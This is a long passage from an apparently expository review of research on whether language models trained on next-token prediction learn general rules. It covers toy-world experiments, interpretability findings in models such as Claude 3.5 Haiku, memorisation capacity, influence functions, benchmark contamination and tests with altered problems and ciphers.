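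With these two changes alone, the network still did not learn Newton's law. When it could use the last 100 positions, linear probes on its activations explained 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. The network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. The third change limited the model to the last two positions. The probes then explained 99.9% of the variation in the force, but only about 90% for the ellipse.

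The physics explains why two positions have this effect. For small time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet's coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10, straight-line motion would take it to 1.20. If it actually reaches 1.19, gravity accounts for the missing 0.01. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to compute something close to the acceleration, so a probe should be able to find it. The result shows that a plain transformer can represent the force, but this depended largely on restricting its input to two positions, and the people who chose that restriction already knew Newton's laws.

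Liu and colleagues' test was also narrower than the original. They used single planets around identical suns and measured success with linear probes. They did not check whether the network would use the force on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

The network with the ellipses predicted better over long stretches than the network with the forces, because using many past positions made it less sensitive to noise. This result is the most relevant to an argument from low loss, since someone who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one without Newton's law. The planets do move in ellipses, so that network had learned a true regularity, but one that transfers less widely than Newton's law.

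### Rules that prediction does not require

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built even simpler worlds, in which learning the rule does not help a model predict its training data. Each world has 1,024 numbered states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one of them, "right" always undoes "left", so if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 leads to state 2. The researchers left 5% of such facts out of the training data, each implied by the rule and the remaining data.

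In ordinary training, the model receives every state along a path and predicts the next one. Models trained this way did no better than chance on the missing facts. This held for transformers and two other types of network, and larger models and longer training did not help. A model can predict any new path made of familiar steps by memorizing where each action leads from each state, which in this world means about 2,000 facts. It can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on such paths without learning that the two actions are opposites.

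Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the intermediate states, so the model had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. Average accuracy on the missing facts rose to 96% for three kinds of rule: that one action undoes another, that the order of two actions doesn't matter, and that one action equals two others in succession. Neither way of training taught a model that repeating an action several times leads back to the start. With paths of two actions, a transformer correctly predicted 95% of the missing facts that followed directly from the data, but only 49% of those that required inferring another missing fact first. Training on paths of four actions raised that 49% to 95%.

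Some of the evidence from artificial worlds is positive. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five standard planning problems. The networks received only the names of the actions, not the conditions each action requires or the effects it has. The researchers extracted explicit rules from the trained networks and gave them to ordinary planning software, which could then solve problems with new starting points and goals. This is a very clear case of transferable structure. However, the training sequences included impossible ones, labelled as such, and written text rarely comes with labelled examples of what cannot happen. The choice of network also mattered, because transformers with the usual form of attention did not generalise to long sequences.

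### From artificial worlds to ordinary text

The taxi, orbit and Othello experiments provide several counterexamples to the claim that a low loss on unseen sequences guarantees that a model has learned the true rules. In each case, more than one internal method can produce nearly the same predictions on the sequences that the source generates. The experiments cannot show how often models of ordinary text reach a low loss without learning the true rules, because researchers chose these worlds for rules that are easy to write down, and the worlds are not a representative sample of what people write about.

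Ordinary text is also far more varied than the training data in these experiments. The orbit model received only positions, whereas books and web pages contain orbits, forces, derivations of one from the other, and exercises with worked answers. A language model is trained to predict all of these, so a method that works only for orbits would leave it with higher loss on the rest. But people usually write about sensible moves and successful plans, so in this respect ordinary text may be closer to championship games and shortest paths than to the random games and random walks from which networks learned the most.

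The same studies include a few small tests on language models, with mixed results at best. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models seating puzzles about three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Much stronger models have appeared since. In the 2025 paper, three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining force values. They mostly did badly, although all of them had surely read Newton's law many times. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than lacked the knowledge to solve it.

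Detkov and Thomson trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 people with invented names. The models almost never inferred who was whose grandparent when the sentences named everyone in a chain, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but they were right 73% of the time when the sentences left out the person in the middle. These models had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, in which parents of parents are grandparents, yet whether they applied that rule still depended on how the new facts were phrased.

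## What has been found inside trained models

Researchers have no list of rules to check a model of ordinary text against, so they look for a computation inside the network, guess what it does, and alter it. If the guess is right, the output should change as they predicted.

### Testing a guess about a network

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that goes with something recognisable in the text, such as a mention of Texas. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. Finding either shows only a correlation, as with the probes that recovered the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, so researchers test for causation by changing the network while it runs. They may switch a feature off, strengthen it, or replace its activations with ones recorded on a different text.

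*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continued with "Austin". It could have used a stored link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have first identified the state as Texas. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", so its representation of the state affects the answer. They also found direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the shortcut and the two-step route.

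Finding the Texas features is harder than changing them, because most of Haiku's neurons respond to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others. The substitute copies Haiku imperfectly, so they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Haiku itself.

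### From memorised sums to a general method

The most complete analysis of this kind is of a tiny network that learned only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, so there were 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs, repeating them thousands of times, and held out the rest.

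The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on held-out sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the trained network uses:

1. Turn each number into a rotation. The number a becomes a × k/113 full turns, for some whole number k.
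2. Combine the rotations for a and b, using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Adding a full turn to a rotation doesn't change the result, so the method wraps around at 113 automatically. With a single value of k, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network adds up the scores from five values of k, and only the right answer gets the highest score for all five.

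The interventions support this account. Removing the waves for any one of the five values from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the network's hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

They could then look back through training to see when the method appeared. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the general method gradually took over on those sums, but neither the training loss nor the held-out loss changed much. The held-out loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

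The usual explanation of grokking is that a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favours whichever can do the task with smaller parameters. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this explanation correctly predicted that a network can also lose a general solution it has already learned. The review adds that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks.

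This is close to what Gwern Branwen imagined when he described a network going from a list of sums to a procedure for addition. But the network in this experiment had no other task to learn, and it never generalised without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity. It also saw a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a language model may see most of its text once. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, training loss and test loss fell together, without the delay.

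Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work that found two algorithms, named "Clock" and "Pizza", in transformers trained on modular addition. A low held-out loss on this task is good evidence that a network has some general method, but it does not show which one.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models turned out to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four base models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and no further training on arithmetic. To find the parts of each model that mattered, they gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with those from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =". The resulting circuit in Llama3-8B preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly the model favoured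 the right answer.

Only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were needed to determine the answer, and most of them followed simple rules. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this sort. No single rule gives the answer. If one rule raises the probability of numbers from 150 to 180 and another does the same for numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 all remain possible, and further rules have to make one of them more probable than the others.

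To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. On average, more of these neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

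The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in training. Its rules built up gradually, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every point. They saw no sign of a general algorithm replacing an earlier method, which is what happens in modular addition, though the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic fairly well.

This result may depend on how the models split numbers into tokens. All four process a number like 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits, and a model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method. The researchers also chose the categories of rules themselves, which could make the mechanism look more like a set of human rules of thumb than it is.

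Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Haiku, although they describe it more favourably. Much like the rules in the base models, Haiku's method uses approximate ranges and last digits. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95.

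The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active where nobody had asked for a sum. It responded in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model was adding. They tested this on only one citation, so there is no success rate.

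A collection of such rules counts as transferable structure. A rule about results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000, and the training text probably did not contain them all. The citation shows that an addition rule can also help in text that looks nothing like an arithmetic exercise. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 does not help with seven-digit numbers, whereas someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length. The rules explain why a model can solve many new problems of a familiar size, but they give little reason to expect success far beyond that size.

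### A rhyme in place before the line begins

Addition problems of this kind need only one token as an answer, but in a rhyming couplet the second line has to end in a rhyme, and the words before it have to lead there. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

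Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that token made Haiku write a line leading to "habit" instead. The change also affected words in the middle of the line, such as "like", so the features did more than select the final word. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token.

The researchers then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly sampled poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The features can therefore control how a line ends, but this result doesn't show how often the model plans an ending without intervention. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because their substitute model lacked the right features. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares implicit planning across language models, also reports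 circuits that resemble those in Haiku.

Training a model to predict one token at a time could produce this planning. Poets often have a rhyme in mind when they start a line, so a good guess about the last word helps the model predict the words leading up to it, which reduces its next-token loss. But the Haiku model has also had post-training, which may have strengthened the planning or even created it.

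### Counting characters in a line

The clearest connection between a mechanism and the prediction of ordinary text comes from a simpler skill, predicting line breaks. Old emails, scanned articles and computer code often have a maximum line length. To predict where a line will break, a model has to compute how many characters the line already has, because its input tokens don't come with character counts.

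In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku could predict the breaks with high probability at every width. In one passage with a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word needs ten, so the line has to break.

Haiku represents the current character count with features that are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, compare this count with the length of previous lines. Several heads respond at different distances from the limit, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left. The model then combines that estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict.

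When the researchers removed the part of the activations that carries the count, the loss rose sharply on line breaks and hardly at all elsewhere. This links one internal structure to better predictions of particular tokens, which an average loss cannot do. In the passage with 42 characters, they also replaced the count with the typical activations for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. They report this result for only one passage, so it doesn't show how reliably the intervention works.

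They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the passage drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and nearly all the disruptive ones came from code or were separators. Inserting "@@" also disrupted Haiku's answers when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. The mechanism for predicting line breaks therefore seems to help Haiku answer questions about length, with the same flaw.

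Michaud and colleagues, who proposed that models learn separate skills called quanta, found that predicting line breaks was among the 400 most prominent skills in a Pythia base model with only 70 million parameters. Training on prediction alone is therefore enough to produce some version of this ability, though not necessarily Haiku's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal attempt to repeat the Haiku study, found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks.

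### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a language model may recall some passages word for word, complete others from common phrases, and use general concepts or procedures elsewhere. They distinguish three levels of understanding, based on concepts, on facts about the world, and on principles that connect many facts. In their view, the higher levels coexist with crude shortcuts, so one should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task rather than how much a model understands in general.

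One example is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in a text, this circuit helps predict "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. It works equally well on a random sequence of tokens that never occurred in training, so it is a general method and not a stored phrase. Researchers first identified it in a two-layer model, and most of the evidence for it in large models comes from their behaviour.

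Haiku also has concepts that work across languages. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features each time. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. Translations of the same passage shared more features in Haiku than in a smaller model. This is good evidence of transfer, because a model that can use one concept in several languages does not have to learn it separately in each.

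The evidence is weaker at the level of principles. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the modular-addition network, which was trained on one small task and no ordinary text. The language models used a mixture of approximate rules and memorised facts even for simple addition.

Correct answers are hard to interpret because a model can mix general methods with shortcuts. Haiku reached "Austin" both through Texas and through a direct association with Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these for almost every prompt they investigated. A model may therefore have a general method but still depend on a shortcut for some questions, and it could fail on those when the shortcut stops working.

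### Selected cases and later training

These findings come from the cases where the methods worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their approach gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful analyses capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their traces also take the attention patterns as given. In the experiment with opposites, an important step worked by changing those patterns, so the traces did not show it.

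The intervention that turned opposites into synonyms required setting the synonym features to six times their normal strength. A network's response to such a large change might not reflect how it ordinarily works, although it is reassuring that the outputs changed in the predicted direction. The line-break study was much more detailed, but it did not establish how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the limit.

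The studies show that certain mechanisms exist, but they don't show what share of a model's problem solving depends on them. All the language models in the detailed studies date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

It is also unclear which mechanisms come from prediction alone. The arithmetic rules can be credited to pretraining because Nikankin and colleagues used base models. At least the basic ability to predict line breaks can also be credited to pretraining. The origins of Haiku's rhyme planning and its use of addition in citations are less certain. Lindsey and colleagues believe that Haiku formed a general feature for harmful requests during post-training by combining narrower features learned in pretraining, and other mechanisms may have a similar history. Applying the same interventions to a base model and its post-trained successor would help to separate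 the effects of pretraining and post-training.

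## Memorised answers, altered problems and new problems

Haiku had two routes to "Austin", and with most test problems too, the model may have remembered the answer instead of working it out. Models learn from so much of the web that the question, or one very like it, may have been in the training text along with its solution. To check, researchers can examine the training text as well as the network, or set problems that cannot have been in that text.

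### How much a model can store

A model that reproduces a passage from its training text has not necessarily stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training passage that asks for 2^100 and answers with the 31-digit number. A model that can multiply could produce the same digits without having seen them. They therefore count information as memorised only if it goes beyond what a good general model of the same kind of text would predict anyway:

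memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

A model's total loss on a passage is the number of bits it needs to encode that passage. The reference model is usually a larger model of the same type, trained on much more text. If a passage has a total loss of 200 bits under the reference model and 150 under the model being studied, the studied model has memorised 50 bits about it. If the studied model's loss is 220 bits, it has memorised nothing about the passage. Whatever a model has learned about the source in general counts as generalisation.

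Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A sequence of 64 random tokens contained 704 bits, so a network with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 such sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

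The researchers then trained models on web text. The models memorised small training sets. Loss on held-out text rose as the amount of data approached the models' capacity, and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen, so generalisation could account for nearly all the completions.

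Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, although this estimate extrapolates from networks with at most 20 million parameters. Memorisation therefore cannot explain low loss on typical text, but the model has room to memorise a popular test. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions. If storing each solution took 200 bits, all of them together would fill about a thousandth of one per cent of the model's capacity.

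Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether networks generalise because they run out of space to memorise. They trained small transformers on modular division, a relative of the clock arithmetic in which researchers first studied delayed generalisation. Some of the networks generalised at once, even though they had well over the capacity needed to memorise every training answer.

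Song and Ye explain this as a race. In their experiments, the number of passes through the data needed to memorise random answers was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 × f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. At f = 0.1, memorising takes fewer than 40 passes, and at f = 0.4 it takes about 1,000. A smaller network may therefore find the general method first, while a larger one memorises the answers and generalises later. The size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which delayed generalisation began, though not exactly. These were tiny networks with a single task, but they show that having room to memorise does not mean that a network will do so.

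### The documents behind an answer

We cannot tell from a model's capacity where a particular answer came from. We could test this directly by removing a document from the training text, training the model again and seeing what changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead used influence functions to estimate a document's effect. The method compares the change in the parameters that makes a document more probable with the change that makes the answer more probable, and corrects for how the rest of the training text constrains the parameters. A document scores highly if giving it more weight in training would have raised the probability of the answer.

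The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their pretraining text, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required calculation. The calculations were two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and simple equations, and each model was given only types it could usually solve.

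For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For calculations, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The sample did contain many of the intermediate results. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the solution in documents outside the top 500.

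The documents that most influenced the models' answers to calculation questions tended to show how to do the calculation. The 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method in code or mathematical notation for every slope question given to the 35-billion-parameter model, and for 16 of the 20 given to the smaller one. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from any two points. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Part of this pattern came from the format of the solutions, but the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar and required no reasoning.

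This is some of the best evidence that models learn something reusable from prediction, because training on a document about a procedure improved answers to questions whose numbers the document did not contain. It does not show that the model carries out the procedure as written, because training on many worked examples could also produce the collection of approximate rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in base models.

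The main limitation is that Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training text. Documents outside the sample might contain the full answers and have more influence than any inside it. They consider this unlikely for small sums, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. The method also left out the effects of training on the attention part of the network, and the effects of the later fine-tuning that both models had received. In a separate check, removing highly ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining the model lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones, so the scores do reflect a real effect on the model.

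Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, searched an entire corpus, the Pile, but with a cruder method. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers and counted how often both occurred in the same document. Then they checked whether Pythia models gave higher probabilities to answers with higher counts. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 and grew with model size. They found no significant correlation for translation or GSM8K, and concluded that better performance on those tasks came from generalisation.

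The conclusion about mathematics is too strong. In this study, generalisation means only that a model's probabilities do not follow the counts, which would also be true of a model that wrote nonsense. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. Translation is better evidence, because larger models translated better and produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the corpus.

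Wang and colleagues also varied how closely the wording of the instructions resembled the training text. Closer wording raised accuracy on TriviaQA by up to 19 percentage points. On GSM8K, the less similar wording did better, but by at most 1.6 points, and all the scores were below 8%. Both studies therefore support a difference between recalling facts and doing calculations, but only Ruis and colleagues examined calculations that the models could do.

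### How test questions leak

Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and solutions. People then copy them into code repositories, papers and teaching pages, and developers collect the copies when they next gather text from the web. Many developers remove documents that share long strings with a known test, but a reworded question gets past such a filter. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which reworded test questions still affected scores. Questions can also end up in post-training data.

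Held-out loss has the same problem when copies of a passage appear in both the training and test text. Morris and colleagues used a web corpus that had already been carefully deduplicated, yet 1–2% of the sequences would have been duplicates after they cut the text into 64-token pieces. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 bits per token on new text and almost zero on passages it has stored. If it has stored 2% of the held-out text, its measured loss falls to 2.94. This error is small, but about as large as the improvement that Gwern Branwen credits to mastering pronouns.

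Leaks can distort benchmark scores more than loss on unseen text, because a benchmark consists entirely of questions that people have a reason to copy. If a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it will score 64%. That is higher than the score of a model that can solve 62% of new problems but has memorised no answers.

### New questions and changed numbers

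The simplest remedy is to write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched it to the original in number of steps and size of answers. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

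Scores fell by up to about 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did consistently worse on them. Models that assigned a higher probability to the original test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had stored some of those questions. Even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on them but still got more than half right.

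The best models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have been more careful about leaks, or the models may have been good enough not to need stored answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from leaks. The GSM1k results are strong evidence that models do not merely recite benchmark answers. However, the new problems resemble the old ones so closely that solving them requires little more than generalising within one familiar type.

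A model can memorise a solution and still be able to solve the problem without it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Several versions ended up copying nearly all the training solutions, yet their accuracy on new problems differed widely. The best predictor of that accuracy was how often a model had reached the right answer by its own steps before it began to copy, which accounted for 88–97% of the variation. However, the researchers chose the threshold for what counted as copying after trying a range of values.

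The researchers also made the models begin a solution with a phrase such as "We know that", which did not match the stored text. A model's accuracy fell sharply on problems it had rarely solved before copying the solution, but it still got most of the problems right that it had usually solved by its own steps first. Finding a test question in the training data therefore does not show whether a model needs to have seen the question to solve it.

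Changing the numbers in a question takes less work than writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Nearly all of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers took this as a sign that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

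They also stressed how much scores varied from one set of 100 questions to another. For Gemma2-9B, a model from Google, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. That is less surprising than it sounds. If a model had an 85% chance of solving every question, luck alone would typically put about 16 points between its best and worst sets. (Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the expected gap somewhat smaller.)

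A later re-examination weakened the result for altered numbers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, leaving out OpenAI's. Because results on fifty versions of one question are not independent, they gave each template its own level of difficulty in their analysis. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

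Rewording the prompt also affected the results. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats, two of which asked the model to write a Python program so that it did not have to do the arithmetic itself. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop in any of the four formats. Their failures seem to reflect errors with larger numbers, or trouble with a particular prompt, more than an inability to find the right steps. A method that relies on approximate rules for numbers of familiar sizes could easily produce such errors with larger numbers.

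The other 12 models may still have been affected, because a test based on 100 original questions can miss a modest drop. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops than the altered numbers. The claim that changing a few numbers exposes a general lack of reasoning now looks weak, but the result for irrelevant clauses still holds for the 2024 models.

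### When the right answer is unlikely text

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model depends on a particular question. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the more specific prediction that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where that likelihood should not matter.

Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. Each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so anyone who knows the number can recover any message, whether or not it makes sense. A predictor, however, uses both the coded letters and what is likely in English. Suppose the letters favour the correct sentence over another by 1,000 to 1, but the other is 100,000 times as common in ordinary writing. A predictor that multiplies the two will rate the wrong sentence 100 times as probable. For ordinary text,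 combining the two in this way is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty.

GPT-4's accuracy varied as they had predicted.

| Task for GPT-4 | What differed | Accuracy in the likely or common case | Accuracy in the unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
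| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. In web text, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common as those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the coded message. GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

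GPT-4 could not have stored the decoded version of every sentence it got right, so it had learned some part of the method. But its success depended on how familiar the task and the answer were, whereas a person who understood the cipher would not expect a shift of 12 to be much harder than a shift of 13.

The effect was weaker in o1, the first model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.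 When the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began with "i", it again did better on the common version.

Tests from 2025 found related errors. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly, but its reasoning was long and included repeated doubts about the result because it "does not make sense in English". Like GPT-4o, it failed to encode a text with a shift of three, even though its intermediate steps were right. Encoded text is always an unlikely string of letters, so this failure fits the original prediction, but it is a single example. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested often got names wrong in two harder ciphers. This may be because names are hard to guess from context, but the same models also made many plain reasoning errors.

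*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) avoids stored answers by generating its problems. It tests whether seven open models can tell if all the conditions in a logical problem can be true at once. A model can score well on this by answering "yes" too often, so the test also requires an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every condition. The paper shows how easily a bias towards one answer can produce a good score, but unlike the cipher experiments, it doesn't vary how likely the answer is as text.

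Among the effects McCoy and colleagues predicted, the strongest evidence is that sensitivity to the probability of the answer persists in reasoning models. The penalty for rare tasks was already hard to detect in o1 unless the task was difficult. The cipher results come from models released by early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Problems nobody had solved

For an altered problem, the training text usually contains a similar problem and a method for solving it, but an unsolved research problem has no published solution to remember. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, in one attempt. Reasoning models had also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for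 school students, by then. The research problem is the better test because Olympiad problems, though new each time, belong to a well-practised type.

Pavlus still regards the scientific interpretation as unsettled. He contrasts these successes with an earlier critique from Apple, which also produced *GSM-Symbolic*. That critique reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. The two findings are compatible, because solving a hard problem shows that a system can apply what it has learned to something new, but not that it can reliably solve every easier problem.

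A model that genuinely solves an open problem cannot have recalled the whole answer, though it may have recalled parts of it, since a proof can combine published results and techniques in a new way. Mathematicians also work this way, and one would expect the same of a model that had learned procedures from many documents. Even if every technique in the proof was familiar, the solution therefore supports the fourth step of the argument, that what a model has learned carries over to new tasks.

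It can be hard to establish whether a problem is still open. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) began with a list of 100 conjectures, mathematical statements that are believed but not proved. Eight turned out to have been settled before the study's cutoff date, six of them by people outside the project, and the researchers later reduced the list to 87. A model that had read one of the outside solutions might have repeated it and appeared to make a discovery. To confirm a new result, researchers therefore need to search the literature as well as check the proof.

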